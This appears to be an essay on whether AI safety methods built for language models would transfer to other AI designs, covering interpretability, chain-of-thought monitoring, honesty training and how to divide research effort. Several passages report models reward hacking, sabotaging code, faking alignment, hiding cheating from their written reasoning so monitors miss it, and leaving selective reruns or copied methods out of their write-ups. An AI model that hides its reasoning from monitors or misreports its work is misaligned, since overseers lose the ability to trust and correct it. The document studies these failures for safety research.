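A probe finds only the concepts someone thought to look for, and an agent trained without human data may use others. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions involving those concepts. People can therefore learn some of what such a system has learned. But chess offers a clear way to check that a concept is useful, and few other activities do.

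Interpretability would transfer more widely if all capable networks represented the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging in this way because they all learn about the same world. They checked whether pictures that a vision model treated as similar had captions that a language model treated as similar. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

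Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one model's internal codes into another's without examples of the same text encoded by both. If this worked between a language model and a world model, researchers could turn the world model's activity into English. But the experiment mainly used models of text, so it is weak evidence about systems that learned from video or from trial and error.

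### Deliberately misaligned models

Researchers also train models to misbehave, to find out how misbehaviour arises and whether their methods would detect it. In one experiment, Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real coding environments in which cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the experiment. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

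Researchers could repeat this experiment on almost any system that learns from rewards, by giving it tasks with loopholes and checking how the rest of its behaviour changes. The findings are less likely to transfer. One plausible explanation for the sabotage is that language models have read many stories in which cheats also lie and betray people, so learning to cheat makes the models more likely to do those things too. An agent trained from scratch, without such stories, might exploit its tasks and become no worse in other ways, or it might become worse for reasons that studies of language models did not uncover. The remedy of telling a model that a shortcut is allowed would not transfer either, because the system has to understand what it is told.

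### Honesty training

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer and then report whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut did not lower the model's score on the task.

Developers could use the same separation of rewards for any agent that can describe its own behaviour in words. A planner without language would need a language model to translate its internal activity, and people would then have to trust the translator as well as the planner. Even in language models, this training may not produce general honesty. The experiments on o3 suggest that a model can be honest because it expects the grader to reward honesty. A grader also scores the confessions, so they may be honest for the same reason.

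### Reading the chain of thought

The hardest case is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads what an agent writes before it acts and raises an alarm if the agent seems to be planning something harmful. Researchers at OpenAI found that GPT-4o could use this method to catch a stronger model, o3-mini, cheating at programming tasks, and that the method could work far better than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

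A monitor cannot read the reasoning of a system that does not reason in words. AlphaZero's search tree shows which moves it considered and how it scored them, but not why. LeCun's planner would predict a series of abstract summaries of future states. Scientist AI and neurosymbolic systems would keep some readable statements, though not necessarily all the reasoning behind them. Researchers sometimes rerun a language model many times from a chosen point in its reasoning to see which step settled the outcome. This technique might carry over, since they could do something similar with a planner's search.

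The method is fragile even in language models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for cheating accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

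If those signs reflect the amount of cheating, then for every 100 cases of cheating at the start, the model mentioned 89 in its reasoning and did not mention 11. By the end there were 126 cases, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

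Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Monitoring is safer if models cannot easily control what they write while reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had little such control. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lot of control. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

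Better models also have less need to write their reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their pretrained versions have lower perplexity. Perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token. For the models in the earlier scaling-law table, it falls from about 13 for the smallest to about 7 for the largest. Scaling up pretraining lowers perplexity, so the standard way of improving a language model also makes its reasoning harder to monitor. The paper also found that RL and training on model-generated text can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder.

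A change of architecture can have the same effect. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more computation that doesn't appear in the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers noticed less visible reasoning in Astra, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki was among those who asked developers in 2025 to measure and report such changes.

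The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has been tracking the properties that make models easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Researchers could therefore lose the ability to monitor models even if the way AI is built doesn't change. Monitoring is still worth using on today's agents, but it does little to prepare researchers for a different kind of AI.

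### How soon a new approach could come

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who consider language models a dead end should still take seriously the possibility of a new approach within a few years. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If an approach is *a* years old and we have no idea how far through its life it is, the chance that another replaces it within *r* years is

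P = r / (a + r)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally big advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16. He expects a shorter wait because there are many more AI researchers than before and AI is starting to help them.

The formula uses no information about AI except a starting date, so its result depends heavily on which date is chosen. Counting from the arrival of reasoning models, about two years ago, would imply a 25% chance of another advance of that size within eight months. Such an advance would leave most safety methods usable, and advances that would make many methods useless are much rarer.

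A new approach would also need time to become dangerous, and Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about how much. Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like design does anything impressive that existing AI cannot, making it superintelligent will take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, which a team of 30 could finish within a year.

Greenblatt expects the new approach to mix with language models at first and to improve more gradually, probably over six months to a few years. He bases part of his argument on Go, where he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman program (7.5 above) would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects slower gains around the time AI matches top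 human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

If Greenblatt is right, researchers will have early versions to test, some of which will contain language models. They may have only a year or less if Byrnes is right, and methods that take longer to adapt won't be ready in time.

AI could shorten the wait by inventing the new approach itself, but so far it has been poor at this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on SDPO, a recent training technique that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen SDPO, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent something as good, without internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training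 time the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have copied methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Newer models that had probably read about SDPO did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partially copying SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. In a different test by the AI company Prime Intellect, where agents had no internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method.

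AI helps much more with improving the existing approach than with inventing a new one. Anthropic thinks Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. METR estimates a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI speeds up refinement more than invention, the first very dangerous AI is more likely to be a language model. But Epoch AI's test involved only one invention, and models have been far more inventive in mathematics, where a program can often check their work.

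### Language models as helpers

Trustworthy language models could do much of the safety work on a new system, even if few methods transferred directly. They could write its tests, repeat old experiments on it, look for mistakes in its training code and block its dangerous actions. Many control methods treat the AI being supervised as a black box, so researchers could use them on a new design with few changes.

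Researchers would have to be able to trust the language models not to sabotage the work and to admit when it has failed. Epoch AI's test is discouraging about whether they would admit failure. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left out its own. Owen and Bye could compare the results with SDPO, but researchers checking safety work on an entirely new kind of AI would have no such reference.

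Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that using AI to supervise AI is unlikely to help with the next approach. A system that keeps learning is hard to spot-check, which is a strong objection to relying on language models to watch a finished system. This difficulty matters less for earlier work, such as testing small prototypes or searching for a better reward function. But a language model that is good at checking a new design will probably also help companies build it sooner, which could do harm.

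### Dividing the effort

A simple model shows how transfer affects the best division of safety research. Let *p* be the probability that the first very dangerous AI is a language model, *x* the share of safety effort that goes to language models, and *t* the share of that work that would transfer to a different design. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of useful work adds the same benefit, and that work on other designs is no use for language models. The expected benefit is

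p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x + t x)

The benefit is highest when moving a little more effort to language models gains as much in the first case as it loses in the second:

p / x = (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − (1 − t) x)

Solving for *x* gives

x = p / (1 − t)

or 1 if the result is greater than 1. The table shows the best share for language models.

| Probability that the dangerous AI is a language model | t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 |
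|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 22% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When *p* is 0.8, all the effort should go to language models if at least a fifth of the work transfers. Alexander's formula gives this value of *p* if language models will become very dangerous in a little over two years and any new approach would replace them as soon as someone invented it.

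Nobody has measured *t*, which weakens this apparently strong case for studying only language models, and wrongly neglecting other designs can do much more harm than wrongly funding them. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and a funder can either spend everything on language models or keep a tenth for other designs. If *t* is 0.2, keeping the tenth does as much harm as losing about 2% of the budget. If *t* is 0.02, failing to keep it does as much harm as losing about 24%.

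Work on other designs may also help with language models. A good theory of corrigibility, for instance, would apply to both. With *p* at 0.8 and *t* at 0.2, the best share for language models would fall from 100% to 80% if half the work on other designs were useful for language models.

On the other hand, systems that do not exist are hard to study. Researchers who prepared for game-playing agents in 2016 could use only part of that work on the chatbots that followed. In the model, making work on other designs half as productive has the same effect as doubling *t*. If *p* is 0.8, all safety work should then go to language models once a tenth of the work on them transfers.

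The model also leaves out time. Researchers could repeat a behavioural test within weeks of getting a working prototype, but a theory of what makes an agent accept correction may take decades. With two years' warning of a new approach, they would have time to redo the tests but not to develop the theory. A sensible hedge would therefore be to spend most of the money on theoretical work now and leave the experiments until there is a prototype to test.

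### Hedging in practice

People who want to concentrate on language models mostly argue that researchers can run experiments on them and the results will be useful even if something else comes next. Byrnes works on brain-like AI instead. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can think that most of the field should study language models and still want the next researcher to study something else, which few people do now. Even a tenth of the roughly 700 people at technical safety organisations would be 70, far more than now work full-time on agent foundations.

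Another way to hedge is to work on protections that do not depend on the AI's design, such as computer security, limits on what any AI system may do without approval, and laws about training dangerous systems. These could provide more time under any approach. They would not give the AI itself good goals, and they would be least reliable against a system much more capable than the people and programs guarding it.

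Hedging against brain-like AI can also speed up its development. Researchers who build a brain-like prototype to study its safety may show a company how to build a better one. This is another reason to begin with theory, though a good theory of how such a system learns could also help its developers.

Funders have hedged somewhat. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Many of these concerned language models, but others included theoretical work and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million commitment, funds research on how AI agents of any kind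 interact. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, has supported Byrnes's work.

Some larger hedges against reliance on language models, including ARIA's programme and LawZero's first product, have moved back towards them for good reasons. But if every funder makes the same decision, the alternatives will all lose support at the same time.

Start-ups building other designs could make hedging much easier. Once AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence has a working agent, the company could let outside researchers try the existing shutdown tests and interpretability methods on it. The researchers could then begin to measure how much of the safety work on language models transfers.
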